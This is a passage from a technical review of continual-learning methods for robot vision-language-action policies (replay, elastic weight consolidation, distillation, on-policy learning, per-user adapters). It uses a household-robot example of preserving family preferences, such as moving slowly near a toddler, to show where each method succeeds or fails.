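With 500 demonstrations per task, the buffer always holds about 100, split equally among the tasks learned so far. The number kept from the first task falls from about 100 to 50 after the second task and 20 after the fifth.

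*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* stored single time steps, each with its camera images and action, instead of whole demonstrations. It usually kept 1,000 random steps per task, or up to 20% of the data. Nothing was thrown out, so the buffer grew with every task. Old examples made up half of every batch.

Replay solves the problem of the two lessons about speed. When the second lesson starts (moving fast in an empty room is fine), the speed and nearness weights are both −0.5. The stored example of fast movement near a person already has the right score, so at first it has no effect. The first training step raises the speed weight, which makes that score too high. From then on, the stored example pushes both weights down, so the nearness weight, which the second lesson could never change by itself, begins to fall. The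 weights stop changing only at 1 for speed and −2 for nearness, where both examples have the right score.

With a step size of 0.5 and both examples in every step, the score for moving fast near a person rises from −1 to −0.25 after one step, then falls back to −0.99 by step 20. A family that used the robot early in this training would find it less careful than before, even though replay was working properly.

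### How much old data is enough?

On LIBERO-Object, the suite that varies which object the robot moves, the vision-language-action model π0 had a negative backward transfer (NBT, a measure of forgetting) of 0.696 after plain sequential training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced this only to 0.608, while replay with 1,000 steps per task reduced it to −0.007, or essentially no forgetting. Results for GR00T were similar, with 0.752 for sequential training, 0.766 for EWC and 0.004 for replay.

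The next table shows how NBT depends on the share of old data kept. The short-task figures are averages over three suites. The last three policies are small and were trained from scratch.

| Policy | Short tasks, 0.2% | Short tasks, 2% | Short tasks, 20% | Long tasks, 0.2% | Long tasks, 2% | Long tasks, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| GR00T | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
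| BC-Diffusion Policy | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| BC-Transformer | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| BC-ViT | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

At 2%, the large pretrained models forgot much less than the small ones on short tasks, with an NBT of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 against 0.4 to 0.5. That's a real advantage, but it isn't the zero forgetting that the abstract says replay sometimes achieves "even with a small replay data size". The introduction gives 2% as its example of a small size. Of the eight results for π0 and GR00T at 2%, only π0's on LIBERO-Object was near zero, at 0.043. On the ten long tasks, GR00T lost about three-fifths of what it had learned. (The small policies' lower scores there mostly reflect how little they had learned.)

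The abstract also says that pretraining "plays a critical role". To test this, Huihan Liu and colleagues compared three versions of π0 with a 20% buffer on the short tasks:

| Version of π0 | Success just after learning | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on images, text and robot data | 0.863 | −0.032 |
| Pretrained on images and text only | 0.899 | 0.016 |
| No pretraining | 0.655 | −0.039 |

With this much old data, the version without any pretraining didn't forget either, but it was worse at learning the tasks. The researchers also tested π0-style models of different sizes, all without pretraining. The smallest had an NBT of 0.11, and the largest had an NBT of zero. So with a big buffer, model size seems to protect old skills, while pretraining mostly helps with new ones. The evidence that pretraining protects against forgetting comes from the smaller buffers, where the fully pretrained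 version forgot less than the others.

Their evidence that lost skills come back quickly also has limits. They let π0 forget a task by training it on the next one with a buffer of only ten time steps, then retrained it on the first task. It regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, depending on the suite, while a small policy needed between 33% and 187%. But the retraining used the old task's entire dataset, not the ten steps in the buffer, so a household robot could recover this way only if somebody had kept all the recordings. They also didn't compare π0 with a model that had never been taught the task, so some of the speed may come from general practice.

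### Replay on real robot arms

Sequential training caused severe forgetting in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with π0.5. After training on five single-arm tasks, the robot scored 20 out of 100 on the first task (stacking bowls) and 0 on the second (hanging up a cup). With replay, it scored 100 and 95. Replay raised the average over all five tasks from 31.4 to 97.2, and the average over five two-armed tasks from 38.3 to 97.2.

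Replay even beat joint training on all five tasks for the same number of steps; joint training averaged 82.6 on the single-arm tasks. Most of the gap comes from one task, pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3. The researchers think the tasks interfere with each other when a robot learns them together. That may be so, but the experiment used a single random seed, so the low score could also be bad luck.

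They then varied the two settings that matter most. In these results, negative values mean forgetting:

| Share of demonstrations kept | Backward transfer | Share of training steps spent on replay | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −8.95 | 5% | −21.1 |
| 2% | +0.25 | 10% | −8.75 |
| 20% | +1.50 | 20% | +1.50 |
| | | 50% | +8.68 |

Cutting the buffer to a tenth of its size had little effect, but replaying from it a quarter as often brought back severe forgetting. Replaying half the time gave the highest score, +8.68, but the robot then learned new tasks less well. Part of that score may be a side effect of this weaker learning, since a task the robot learns badly at first has more room to improve later.

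A 0.2% buffer did far better here than in simulation, where it preserved almost nothing, but the percentages aren't comparable. Zhu and colleagues' procedure always keeps at least one complete demonstration of each task, which shows the robot every part of the job. Their 2% buffer still has two complete demonstrations per task at the end. The 0.2% buffer in the simulated tests held only ten time steps per task, scattered across all of that task's demonstrations.

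The same settings stopped working when the researchers alternated single-arm and two-armed tasks in a series of ten. While practising with one arm, the robot learned to keep the other still, and it got much worse at the two-armed tasks. Raising replay to 30% of steps and drawing two-armed examples twice as often as single-arm ones brought backward transfer to −2.7. Something similar could happen to a rule about people. If nobody is in the room during the dishwasher demonstrations, each one trains the robot to move without regard to people, and it may need extra replay of the examples with the toddler.

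### What random sampling misses

A robot has to get every part of a task right, and some parts are over in a moment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASER*, divide the task of putting a book in a desk caddy into four phases: reaching for the book, carrying it, inserting it and letting go. Letting go takes up the last 7% of the demonstration. If a buffer holds B time steps chosen at random, a phase that lasts d out of a total of D steps can expect

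b = B · d / D

of them, so letting go gets 7 places out of 100. The researchers call this *phase starvation*. Their remedy gives every phase the same number of places, however short it is.

PHASER also replays some old phases more often than others. Each one gets a priority score when the robot starts a new task:

U = S · (D_A − 0.5 · (1 − D_A)).

Here S measures how similar the old phase is to the new one in its instruction and camera images, and D_A runs from 0 for identical movements to 1 for opposite ones. The chance of replaying a phase is proportional to exp(U / 0.25). Phases that look like the new task but need a different movement score highest, because new training is most likely to overwrite the old response in those phases. For example, if two old phases both have S = 0.9 but D_A is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, their scores are 0.63 and −0.18, and the robot replays the first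 about 25 times as often. The differences in the experiments were usually much smaller.

With buffers of about the same size, PHASER's final success rate was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than plain replay's for all three VLAs on both suites of tasks. With OpenVLA-OFT on the long tasks, for example, PHASER reached 85.8% and plain replay 54.6%. Plain replay had the better forgetting score in that case, but only because the robot had learned the tasks less well to begin with.

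The equal shares seem to matter more than the priorities. With priorities alone, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the long tasks fell to 23.4%, apparently because the robot kept practising a few phases and neglected the rest. In another test, the researchers removed the first phase of every task from the buffer and gave its space to the others. Success fell from 48.6% to 16.0%, below the 31.4% for plain replay. This is good evidence that a missing phase can ruin a task, but it is slightly weaker than they suggest, because the last task in the series also scored zero and had no later training to make the robot forget it.

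Finding the phases can also go wrong. In the main tests, people marked the boundaries between phases. An automatic method did about as well in most cases, but with OpenVLA-OFT on the suite that varies the goal, success fell from 87.8% with human-marked boundaries to 63.6% with automatic ones. The paper describes this as still about 30 points above plain replay, but it reports 77.6% for plain replay, which is 14 points higher than the automatic method.

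A robot can also forget what to do in situations missing from the stored data. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a VLA to put a bowl on a stove, then taught it to put the bowl on a cabinet while replaying 100 stored frames of the first task. Before learning the second task, it put the bowl on the stove in 43 of 50 attempts in one training run and 39 of 50 in another. After learning it, the VLA put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 attempts when asked to put it on the stove. Doubling the number of old examples in each training step didn't fix this.

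The researchers compared the policy before and after it learned the second task. Its outputs had changed 22 times as much on frames outside the buffer as on stored frames in one run, and 68 times as much in the other, although all the frames came from the same demonstrations. Their explanation is that two policies that behave identically on every stored example have the same training loss, even if they differ elsewhere, and repeating those examples doesn't change this. Training therefore does not directly favour the policy that remembers. The policy may still generalise from the stored examples, but this isn't guaranteed.

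Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before the new task. During training, the robot pairs camera images from the new task with old instructions and learns to produce the same output as the frozen copy. This needs no extra old recordings. The household robot, for example, would give the old policy an image of a scene with the dishwasher open and the instruction "put the mug down with the handle outward", then train the new policy to match the output. The old policy's output could be wrong in an unfamiliar scene, and the new policy would then learn the mistake.

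### Retrieving similar experiences

*ExpReS-VLA* (Syed, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) chooses which old examples to replay according to what the robot is looking at. It keeps the last 50 successful attempts and the last 50 failures. For each new training example, it searches both stores for the five most similar scenes, then adds three successes and two failures from these to the batch, with the failures serving as examples of what to avoid.

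Retrieval improved performance more than ordinary replay. Average success on LIBERO rose from 77.9% for the original OpenVLA to 80.7% with replay only, 85.3% with retrieval only and 88.7% with the full system. After 12 demonstrations on a real robot arm, the full system succeeded in 98% of attempts even with new backgrounds or objects, compared with 32% for ordinary fine-tuning.

But these tests measure how well a robot adapts to its surroundings. The paper doesn't report teaching the robot a series of tasks and then retesting the first, so it offers no direct test of its claim to make forgetting "architecturally impossible". That claim relies on the buffers and on freezing the visual encoder. Freezing alone is not enough to prevent forgetting, since GR00T's visual encoder and language model were both frozen in the simulated experiments and it still forgot nearly everything without replay.

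The buffers wouldn't preserve the grandmother's mug preference for long either. A full buffer drops its oldest entry first, so 50 newer successes push out the last example of the handle facing outward. A busy household robot could complete 50 jobs in a day or two. Until then, retrieval would seldom pick that example during the dishwasher lessons, because it selects similar scenes, and 89% of what it retrieved came from the task the robot was already practising. The system also labels attempts only as successes or failures. If a mug reaches the shelf with its handle against the wall, the robot records the attempt as a success and later practises it.

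### Is simple replay enough?

These studies are all consistent with some replay being much better than none, but they differ on whether random examples are enough. Huihan Liu and colleagues conclude that large VLAs may not need increasingly complex methods, and Zhu and colleagues got excellent results from random demonstrations once they had tuned the settings. But *PHASER* and *Beyond Expert Replay* found heavy losses under random sampling.

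Buffer size explains some of this. The failures in *Beyond Expert Replay* occurred with a buffer of 100 frames per task, and GR00T also forgot a lot at that size in the study that recommends simple replay.

Robot pretraining doesn't fully explain how well replay works. On the suite that varies the goal, π0 without robot pretraining stored 1,000 steps per task, reached 83% success just after learning, and had an NBT of 0.03. In the PHASER experiments, QwenGR00T also stored 1,000 steps per task, but with plain replay it ended at 51.6% after an average fall of 46.7 points. Both models trained for 10,000 steps per task, with four new and four old examples in each step. The PHASER paper suggests that QwenGR00T did badly because the part that produces its actions had little pretraining, but that was also true of this version of π0. The models differ in other ways too, and QwenGR00T's learning rate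 was 20 times higher. Larger training steps do more damage, so a lower learning rate might have prevented much of the forgetting that PHASER was used to reduce, though neither study tested this.

Manufacturers can probably rely on simple replay when the buffer includes several complete demonstrations of everything the robot must remember. A preference taught with four nudges doesn't meet that condition.

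### Which examples of a preference to keep

The reward model with a third input, speed × nearness, shows how replay can fail even when the right lesson is in the buffer. After the first lesson, fast movement near a person scored −1 and slow movement scored −1/3, so the robot would slow down. If the model then learns the second lesson while replaying the first, training settles at the weights (1, −1, −1). Fast movement near a person still scores −1, matching the stored example, but slow movement there now also scores −1, so the robot no longer has any reason to slow down.

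The buffer held only the behaviour the family disliked. If it also holds an example of slow movement near a person, with a target of 0, training arrives at (1, 0, −2) and the robot slows down again. For a reward model, this is a reason to store comparisons, which record both the movement the user rejected and the one they wanted.

If the robot saves the movement it had planned along with the user's correction, it can replay the two as a comparison. Saving the plan is especially important for nudges, because replaying a nudge without it would mostly teach the robot to carry on as before.

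A policy that learns by copying needs stored demonstrations, most obviously ones that show the preference together with the instruction that asked for it. It would also help to keep some demonstrations of the same task without the preference, since matching pairs helped policies in *LIBERO-PeRM* connect the behaviour to the user's words instead of the kitchen. The benchmark's mixed training, which is like replaying all the old data, also kept ordinary skills much better than training in sequence did. Each recording should include who gave the lesson and when, because replay will preserve an outdated preference as well as a current one.

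### Why random replay may lose a rare preference

Suppose the robot has 500 demonstrations of shelving mugs, and only four of them show the handle facing outward. Under Zhu and colleagues' procedure, 100 of the 500 go into the buffer at first, and there is a 41% chance that they include none of the four. By the time the robot has learned ten tasks, only ten mug demonstrations remain in the buffer, and the chance that all four are gone is 92%.

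The remaining demonstrations show mugs going onto the shelf with the handle in any direction, so each replay further trains the robot to ignore the grandmother's preference. The replay method would still get a perfect score on a test for forgotten skills.

Some preferences also appear only briefly within a demonstration. If the robot turns the mug only in the last 7% of the movement, a buffer of ten random time steps has about a 48% chance of missing the turn. By contrast, a robot that passes the toddler at half speed takes twice as long, so random sampling of time steps picks up twice as many examples of the slow movement.

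The natural fix is to reserve places in the buffer for each preference, as PHASER does for each phase, but PHASER's priority score might not suit preferences. It treats an old movement that closely resembles the new one as redundant, so that movement is replayed less. Carrying a mug slowly follows the same path as carrying it quickly, so unless the system's summary of the movement includes speed, the slow version would get low priority.

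Reserved places also can't cover situations that never came up. The family may have corrected the robot's speed in the kitchen and the hallway but never on the stairs. *Beyond Expert Replay* suggests that repeating the kitchen examples more often wouldn't do much to correct its speed on the stairs. For a safety rule, recording new examples there, with a dummy in place of the child, would be better.

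### Recordings from a home

Storing old data is a fairly small problem. Zhu and colleagues' whole dataset of 4,000 demonstrations, recorded with four cameras, takes up 35 GB. A buffer of 100 average-sized demonstrations would need less than 1 GB, and it wouldn't grow as the robot learned more tasks. Reserving places for every preference would add to this, but a household probably has only dozens of preferences.

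Several systems save space by storing the output of the robot's visual encoder instead of the images. Syed and colleagues store each image in 4,096 bytes, 97% less than the 150,528 it would take uncompressed. The saving over ordinary video would be smaller. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) stores image and text features along with the robot's movements, which also avoids reprocessing the old images at every replay. But if the manufacturer replaces the encoder, the robot can't read its old examples.

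Privacy is harder to deal with. Recordings of preference lessons usually include people, because someone has to be there to correct the robot, and an example of slowing down near the toddler has to include the toddler. Visitors may be recorded without having agreed to it. Storing encoder outputs doesn't make the recordings anonymous, since Syed and colleagues mention using a trained decoder to reconstruct the original observations when necessary.

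Where training happens also matters. Zhu and colleagues trained on eight data-centre graphics cards, which families don't usually own, so a robot using their method would probably send its recordings to the manufacturer. Syed and colleagues' system adapts in 31 seconds on a single consumer card, so the recordings could stay in the house.

Another approach keeps no recordings. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) uses a model that can generate future camera images as well as actions. Before learning a new task, the model generates demonstrations of the old ones and trains on them. The method also worked on a real arm in a series of three tasks. It can preserve a preference only if the generated demonstrations still show the mug's handle facing outward. If the model has started to drift back to its usual way of shelving mugs, it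 will generate demonstrations of that, and training on them will reinforce the error. A model that can generate pictures of the family's kitchen also still holds private information, in a form that is harder to delete than a file.

A reward model like the one in the speed example needs much less stored data. Each stored example is a few numbers for speed, distance and score, with no picture of anyone. But this works only for preferences that such measurements can express, and a VLA that acts directly on camera images can't be trained on these numbers.

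Deleting recordings can also weaken a robot's learned habits. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation of preferences, an absent user's habit faded further once the program stopped replaying her corrections. If the toddler's parents delete every recording that shows their child, they also delete the examples that keep the robot slowing down near the child, and the next set of lessons could begin to erase that habit.

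## Can limits on how far the network changes protect preferences?

Besides replaying old data, designers can limit how far new training moves the network from its earlier state. This approach, *regularisation*, adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the network changes. Some methods penalise changes to the network's weights, and others changes to its outputs. The robot experiments with both types measure skills rather than preferences. The COPR method does target preferences, but it works on text.

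### Penalising changed weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new data, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value at the end of the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher term F_i estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that weight. To calculate it, a program runs the policy on old data, measures how steeply the log-probability of each action changes with the weight, squares that slope and averages the results. If changing a weight hardly affects the robot's actions, F_i is close to 0 and later training can move the weight freely.

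In the two-weight reward model, both weights are −0.5 after the first lesson, that moving fast near a person is bad. The score depends equally on both weights, so both Fisher terms are 1. With λ = 1, learning that fast movement in an empty room is good means minimising

½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w1 + 0.5)² + ½(w2 + 0.5)².

Training settles at w = (0.25, −0.5). Fast movement near a person now scores −0.25 instead of the target −1, and fast movement in an empty room scores 0.25 instead of the target 1. Without EWC, the old lesson was off by 1.5 and the new one was exact. With EWC, each is off by 0.75, so the model forgets half as much of the old lesson but learns only half of the new one.

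Changing λ only shifts the error between the lessons. The error is 1.5/(1 + λ) on the old lesson and 1.5λ/(1 + λ) on the new one, so the total is always 1.5. At λ = 9, the model retains the lesson about the toddler well, with an error of 0.15, but has barely learned the one about the empty room, with an error of 1.35.

The weights (1, −2) would satisfy both lessons, but EWC can't reach them because it protects each weight separately. The lesson about the toddler only requires the two weights to add up to −1. The full Fisher matrix captures this, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Here all four entries are 1, and the penalty becomes

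(λ/2)(Δ1 + Δ2)²,

where Δ1 and Δ2 are the changes in the two weights. Raising the speed weight by 1.5 and lowering the nearness weight by 1.5 costs nothing, so training arrives at (1, −2). The usual shortcut keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, and with it loses the information that a change in one weight can make up for a change in another.

Large networks need the shortcut because the full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026, *Simple Recipe Works*). For a VLA with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries. The information the shortcut discards may help explain why EWC hardly reduced forgetting in the VLAs that Huihan Liu and colleagues tested.

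### Penalising changed outputs

*Distillation* limits changes in the network's behaviour by training the current policy to match a frozen copy of the old one, called the teacher. *Beyond Expert Replay* did this with images from the new task. The version here uses stored situations from old tasks and penalises any difference between the two policies' outputs.

In the two-weight model, the teacher gives fast movement near a person a score of −1. The current model's score differs from the teacher's by Δ1 + Δ2, so squaring the difference gives the same penalty as the full Fisher matrix. Training again reaches (1, −2), but without the need to calculate a matrix. The two penalties match exactly only because this model is simple.

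The stored situations don't need labels, which is an advantage over replay. In the version with a third input, speed × nearness, replay needed a second example, with its own target score, to keep the robot slow near people. With distillation, someone only has to supply the situation "slow, near a person". The teacher already gives it −1/3, which is better than the −1 for fast movement there. If the network matches both scores while it learns about the empty room, its weights become (1, −1/3, −5/3), and the robot still slows down near the toddler.

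### Six tasks on a real robot

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, used distillation on a real robot that learned six short tasks by trial and error, with a person correcting it as it practised. The tasks included inserting a plug, hanging up a toothbrush and closing a phone box. For each new task, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the current policy as the teacher, and save its outputs on stored situations from earlier tasks.
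2. Let the robot practise the new task, and update the policy using the results.
3. After each of these updates, make one distillation update, drawing equally on all the earlier tasks.
4. Once the robot has learned the task, store some of its data. The current policy becomes the next teacher.

The method also restricts which updates can change a small trainable layer that processes camera images for both the policy and a network that estimates future reward. Distillation can change this layer, but the policy's updates for the new task can't. Training on the fourth task didn't converge when the researchers let both change the layer. When they let neither change it, the robot retained fewer than four tasks and took over 25 minutes to learn the new one.

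The table shows average success on all tasks learned so far, in percent:

| Method | After 2 tasks | After 4 tasks | After 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate policies, merged by distillation | 100 | 93.0 | 51.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with all old data | 81.5 | 56.5 | 26.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with EWC | 56.5 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 50.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

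A score of 16.7% means that the robot could do only the latest of the six tasks. EWC's final score was no higher, but this was a weak test of the method. Li, Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 and then divided the penalty by the number of weights in the policy, which probably made the penalty too small to have much effect.

The poor result for old data is more surprising, since replay worked so well for robots that learn by copying demonstrations. This robot kept every old recording but used them to relearn the value of each action from rewards, whereas CIDER copies the teacher's behaviour. Equal sampling also matters, because CIDER's average fell to 78% when the researchers let tasks with more stored data take a larger share of the distillation updates.

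CIDER learned each new task in about 10 to 20 minutes. The 100% scores come from 100 attempts per task, but the reported spread comes from repeated testing, not repeated training. With two other task orders, CIDER averaged 96.2% and 98.4%, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one lucky order.

In distillation, the teacher outputs a whole action, so a policy that matches it on stored images should also preserve how the robot closed the box. Success rates don't capture this, and Li, Xu and colleagues didn't measure it. Their policy works out the task from what it sees, with no instruction or information about who is asking, so it couldn't turn the mug's handle outward for the grandmother and leave it alone for everyone else in the same kitchen.

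How the program compares outputs makes a large difference. When the researchers penalised the squared difference between actions, success on the first task fell to 17% after the second. With *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, it stayed at 100%. The policy outputs a bell curve of possible actions, and for two curves with the same spread σ, the KL divergence is

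(μ − μ_T)² / (2σ²),

where μ and μ_T are the average actions of the policy and the teacher. The penalty is therefore strict where the teacher is sure of itself, as it needs to be when inserting a plug.

This could give the least protection to preferences that the robot has only half learned. If the teacher turns the mug with a spread of 10°, the penalty for a 20° error is 2. If four nudges have left the teacher with a spread of 40°, the penalty for the same error is 0.125.

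Small losses can also build up, because each policy becomes the teacher of the next. If every round preserved 95% of a preference, ten rounds would leave about 60%. Keeping the original teacher for each preference would avoid this, but it would require storing more networks or their outputs.

### Preserving people's rankings in a language model

*COPR* (2024) applies an output penalty to preferences directly. People rank several answers to each prompt, and the method turns the ranking into target probabilities:

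P*(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here π_old(y) is the probability that the model gave answer y before the lesson. The value r(y) rises in equal steps from the worst answer to the best, and β controls how strongly the ranking affects the target. With two answers, r is −0.5 for the worse one and 0.5 for the better one. If the model originally gave both answers equal probability and β is 1, the target probability for the better answer is 73%.

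COPR stops at a fixed target of 73%, which is useful when training repeats old examples. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, keeps widening the gap between the better and the worse answer, so the model can overfit to those examples.

When the model learns a new set of preferences, COPR measures how far the model already is from each older target on stored prompts and uses that distance as a limit. The penalty strengthens when training exceeds the limit and weakens when training stays within it. This avoids the need to choose one λ in advance, as EWC requires. But COPR resets the limit for each new set of preferences, so whatever the model lost in one round falls within the limit for the next.

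In the paper's tests, COPR outperformed other continual-learning methods on reward scores, GPT-4 ratings and human ratings. But those tests involved answering prompts rather than controlling a robot. To use the method on a robot, someone would have to rank whole movements, such as two ways of shelving a mug, and the policy would have to provide the probability of each. VLAs such as π0.5 don't provide that directly.

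### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot that learns from its own attempts may stay close to its old behaviour even without a penalty for changing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on three language-model tasks and one simulated robot task. The robot learned to pick up a can, and the researchers then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skill.

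Their explanation is that the reinforcement learning was *on-policy*, meaning the robot trained on actions its current policy had just produced. Training makes successful actions more likely, so behaviour shifts gradually from what the robot already does. Imitation learning trains the robot to copy someone else's actions, even if they are very different from its own.

Whether a robot trains on its own successes or copies a person could matter a great deal for preferences. Suppose it handles cups gently in 80% of its attempts and briskly in the rest, and both ways get them into the dishwasher equally often. Then 80% of its successes are also gentle, so training on them gives it no push to change, whereas copying a person who moves briskly teaches it to be brisk.

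The protection disappears when the preferred manner earns less reward. If brisk handling works 90% of the time and gentle handling 60%, gentle attempts make up 73% of the successes in the first round. If the robot learns in each round to reproduce the mix of successes from the round before, the gentle share falls to 6% after ten rounds.

A preference for slow movement faces a similar problem. Like most reinforcement learning methods, CIDER discounts later rewards, in its case by 4% per time step. At ten steps a second, succeeding one second later is worth about a third less. A robot trained this way would have a reason to speed past the toddler unless the reward also accounted for that preference.

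Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on digits only. The KL divergence between its old and new outputs on digits explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights, scaled by the Fisher terms much as in EWC, explained 58%. In their language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. This favours limiting changes in outputs rather than in weights, although penalising a quantity that predicts forgetting won't necessarily prevent it.

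The divergence is also an average over the new task. If no dishwasher lesson takes place near the toddler, the robot's behaviour around the toddler could change a lot without affecting the divergence.

The advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the training data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the outputs of one that had learned by reinforcement, the second model retained just as much. In the digit experiment, imitation beat reinforcement learning when the labels were as close as possible to the network's old outputs. A manufacturer might therefore reduce forgetting by choosing the successful dishwasher demonstrations that are closest to how the robot already moves.

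Hu and colleagues found an even larger difference between on-policy learning and imitation in simulated VLAs. On ten tasks that differ in where objects are placed, OpenVLA-OFT had a negative backward transfer of 0.3 percentage points with on-policy learning and a LoRA adapter, compared with 78.7 points with imitation. Success on tasks outside the training series rose from 51.5% to 57.1% with on-policy learning but fell to 1.1% with imitation. Adding EWC to the on-policy version made it learn less without clearly helping it remember.

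The adapter also seems to have been essential. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, forgetting rose to 40.9 points. But that version's success rate fell from roughly 57% at the start to 7.3% at the end, so its training may simply have broken down.

How well the robot performs at the start also matters, because it can learn from its own successes only if it has some. Hu and colleagues trained with about 50,000 simulated attempts, far more than a family would tolerate.

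In *CIDER*, by contrast, a robot trained with reinforcement learning alone forgot every earlier task. Its network was much smaller, and it trained on stored attempts and human corrections as well as fresh attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study reinforcement learning with this mix of data, but it is closer to how a family would teach. If the robot almost never turns a mug's handle outward, the grandmother has to step in and show it, and learning from her correction isn't on-policy because the action wasn't the robot's own. On-policy learning might preserve her preference during the dishwasher lessons, but it is a poor way to teach the preference in the first place.

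### When the weights stay the same but the behaviour changes

None of these limits covers the scaling that converts a network's outputs into physical movements. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, warns that a change in scaling can make a robot move differently even if its weights and outputs stay the same. EWC would not detect this change, and neither would distillation if it compares outputs before the software scales them.

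*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of scaling on real robot arms, using π0.5 and four series of five tasks. When the scale was recalculated for each new task, backward transfer averaged −22.7 points out of 100, which means substantial forgetting. The paper's method sets the scale once, from eight general movements recorded before the first task. This brought backward transfer to 0.1 and raised the average final score from 59.0 to 95.3.

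Keeping the scale from the first task prevented forgetting just as well, with a backward transfer of 0.4, but the final score averaged only 77.0. The robot did badly when the series began with a task such as pressing a button, because the small movements gave a scale too narrow for later tasks. A scale 2.5 times as wide as the calibrated one lowered scores by about 24 points in the two series where the researchers tried it.

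Hong and colleagues used imitation with replay throughout, so their results don't show whether on-policy learning forgets less. They do show that a fair comparison has to keep the scale fixed, because otherwise a scaling fault could look like a weakness of the learning method. The scores also measure only task progress, so to test a preference about speed, researchers would need to record how fast the arm moves.

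### Protecting the task but not the manner

A penalty protects whatever the designer's estimate rates as important, which for a household robot may be the task itself and not how the user wants it done. In the earlier example, only four of the 500 mug-shelving demonstrations show the handle facing outward. One weight might matter for grasping in all 500, and another might matter just as much for turning the handle, but only in those four. The Fisher term is an average over demonstrations, so if it is 1 for the grasping weight, it is 4/500, or 0.008, for the handle weight.

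If new training pulls the handle weight from −0.5 toward 1, as it did with the speed weight, EWC with λ = 1 lets the handle weight reach 0.99. With a Fisher term of 1, the weight would stop at 0.25. Raising λ to 125 would also stop the weight at 0.25, but it would make the grasping weight 125 times harder to change, and the robot would struggle to learn how to grip plates.

Estimating importance from the four handle demonstrations alone would only partly help. Those demonstrations also involve grasping and carrying, so much of the penalty would still apply to weights that the task needs.

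Distillation has a similar weakness. If the stored situations are mostly ordinary mug-shelving, the policy can match the teacher almost perfectly on average and still lose the grandmother's preference. As with replay, each preference would need its own share of the stored situations.

COPR's penalty comes closest to protecting how a task is done, because it depends only on the relative likelihoods of the ranked answers. A robot version could store pairs of movements that both get the mug onto the shelf, one with the handle outward and one with it against the wall, and apply a penalty when training makes the second more likely relative to the first. Since both movements complete the task, the robot couldn't avoid the penalty just by getting the mug onto the shelf.

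## Can each user's preferences be kept in separate modules?

Designers can freeze the shared network and train a small module for each user or preference, whereas penalties only slow the changes to shared weights. When the grandson teaches the robot something, training changes his module but not the grandmother's. Robot experiments have tested whether frozen modules prevent the forgetting of skills, but not of preferences. Two methods built for users' preferences, PRoP and *TacStyle*, have worked on real robot arms, but their experiments don't check whether an old preference survives later training.

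### Adapters

The most common module is a LoRA adapter. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A, so the output becomes

Wx + BAx.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W. To switch users, the robot replaces one user's A and B with another's.

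The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that training LoRA modules matched full fine-tuning on tasks for a Franka robot arm while updating only 1.4% of the weights. It also warns that a low rank doesn't guarantee that earlier skills survive.

Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why in *CLARE*, where they taught a robot policy ten long simulated tasks in sequence. In one version, they trained a LoRA adapter on each task and merged it into the main weights before starting the next. This version had a negative backward transfer (NBT) of 71.6 points, almost as bad as the 74.7 for updating the whole network. Li and colleagues' policy, also trained with LoRA, had the same trouble keeping its ordinary skills.

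CLARE freezes all the old weights and adds new adapters for each task. Its NBT was 1.9 on the long tasks and below 1 on two other suites, while replay with half old data in each batch scored between 21 and 25. CLARE also learned the long tasks almost as well as full fine-tuning, with success rates just after learning of 75.0% and 76.1% respectively. On a real arm that learned five tasks, CLARE's NBT was −2.9, compared with 76.9 for the merged adapters and 17.1 for replay, though each test had only ten attempts. So the protection comes from giving each task its own frozen adapter, and a small shared adapter offers very little.

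Separate modules can also resolve a true conflict, such as the grandmother's and grandson's opposite requests about speed in the hallway. If the shared weights of the two-weight reward model stay frozen at (0, 0), her module learns (−0.5, −0.5) and his learns (0.5, 0.5). Each person gets the score they asked for, regardless of who teaches first, as long as the robot loads the right module.

### A library of skills that keep changing

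Modules don't prevent forgetting if training keeps updating them. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LOTUS*, gave a robot a growing library of skills, each with its own policy. For every new task, their method:

1. cuts the demonstrations into segments, according to how similar the camera images look;
2. assigns each segment to an existing skill if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new skill;
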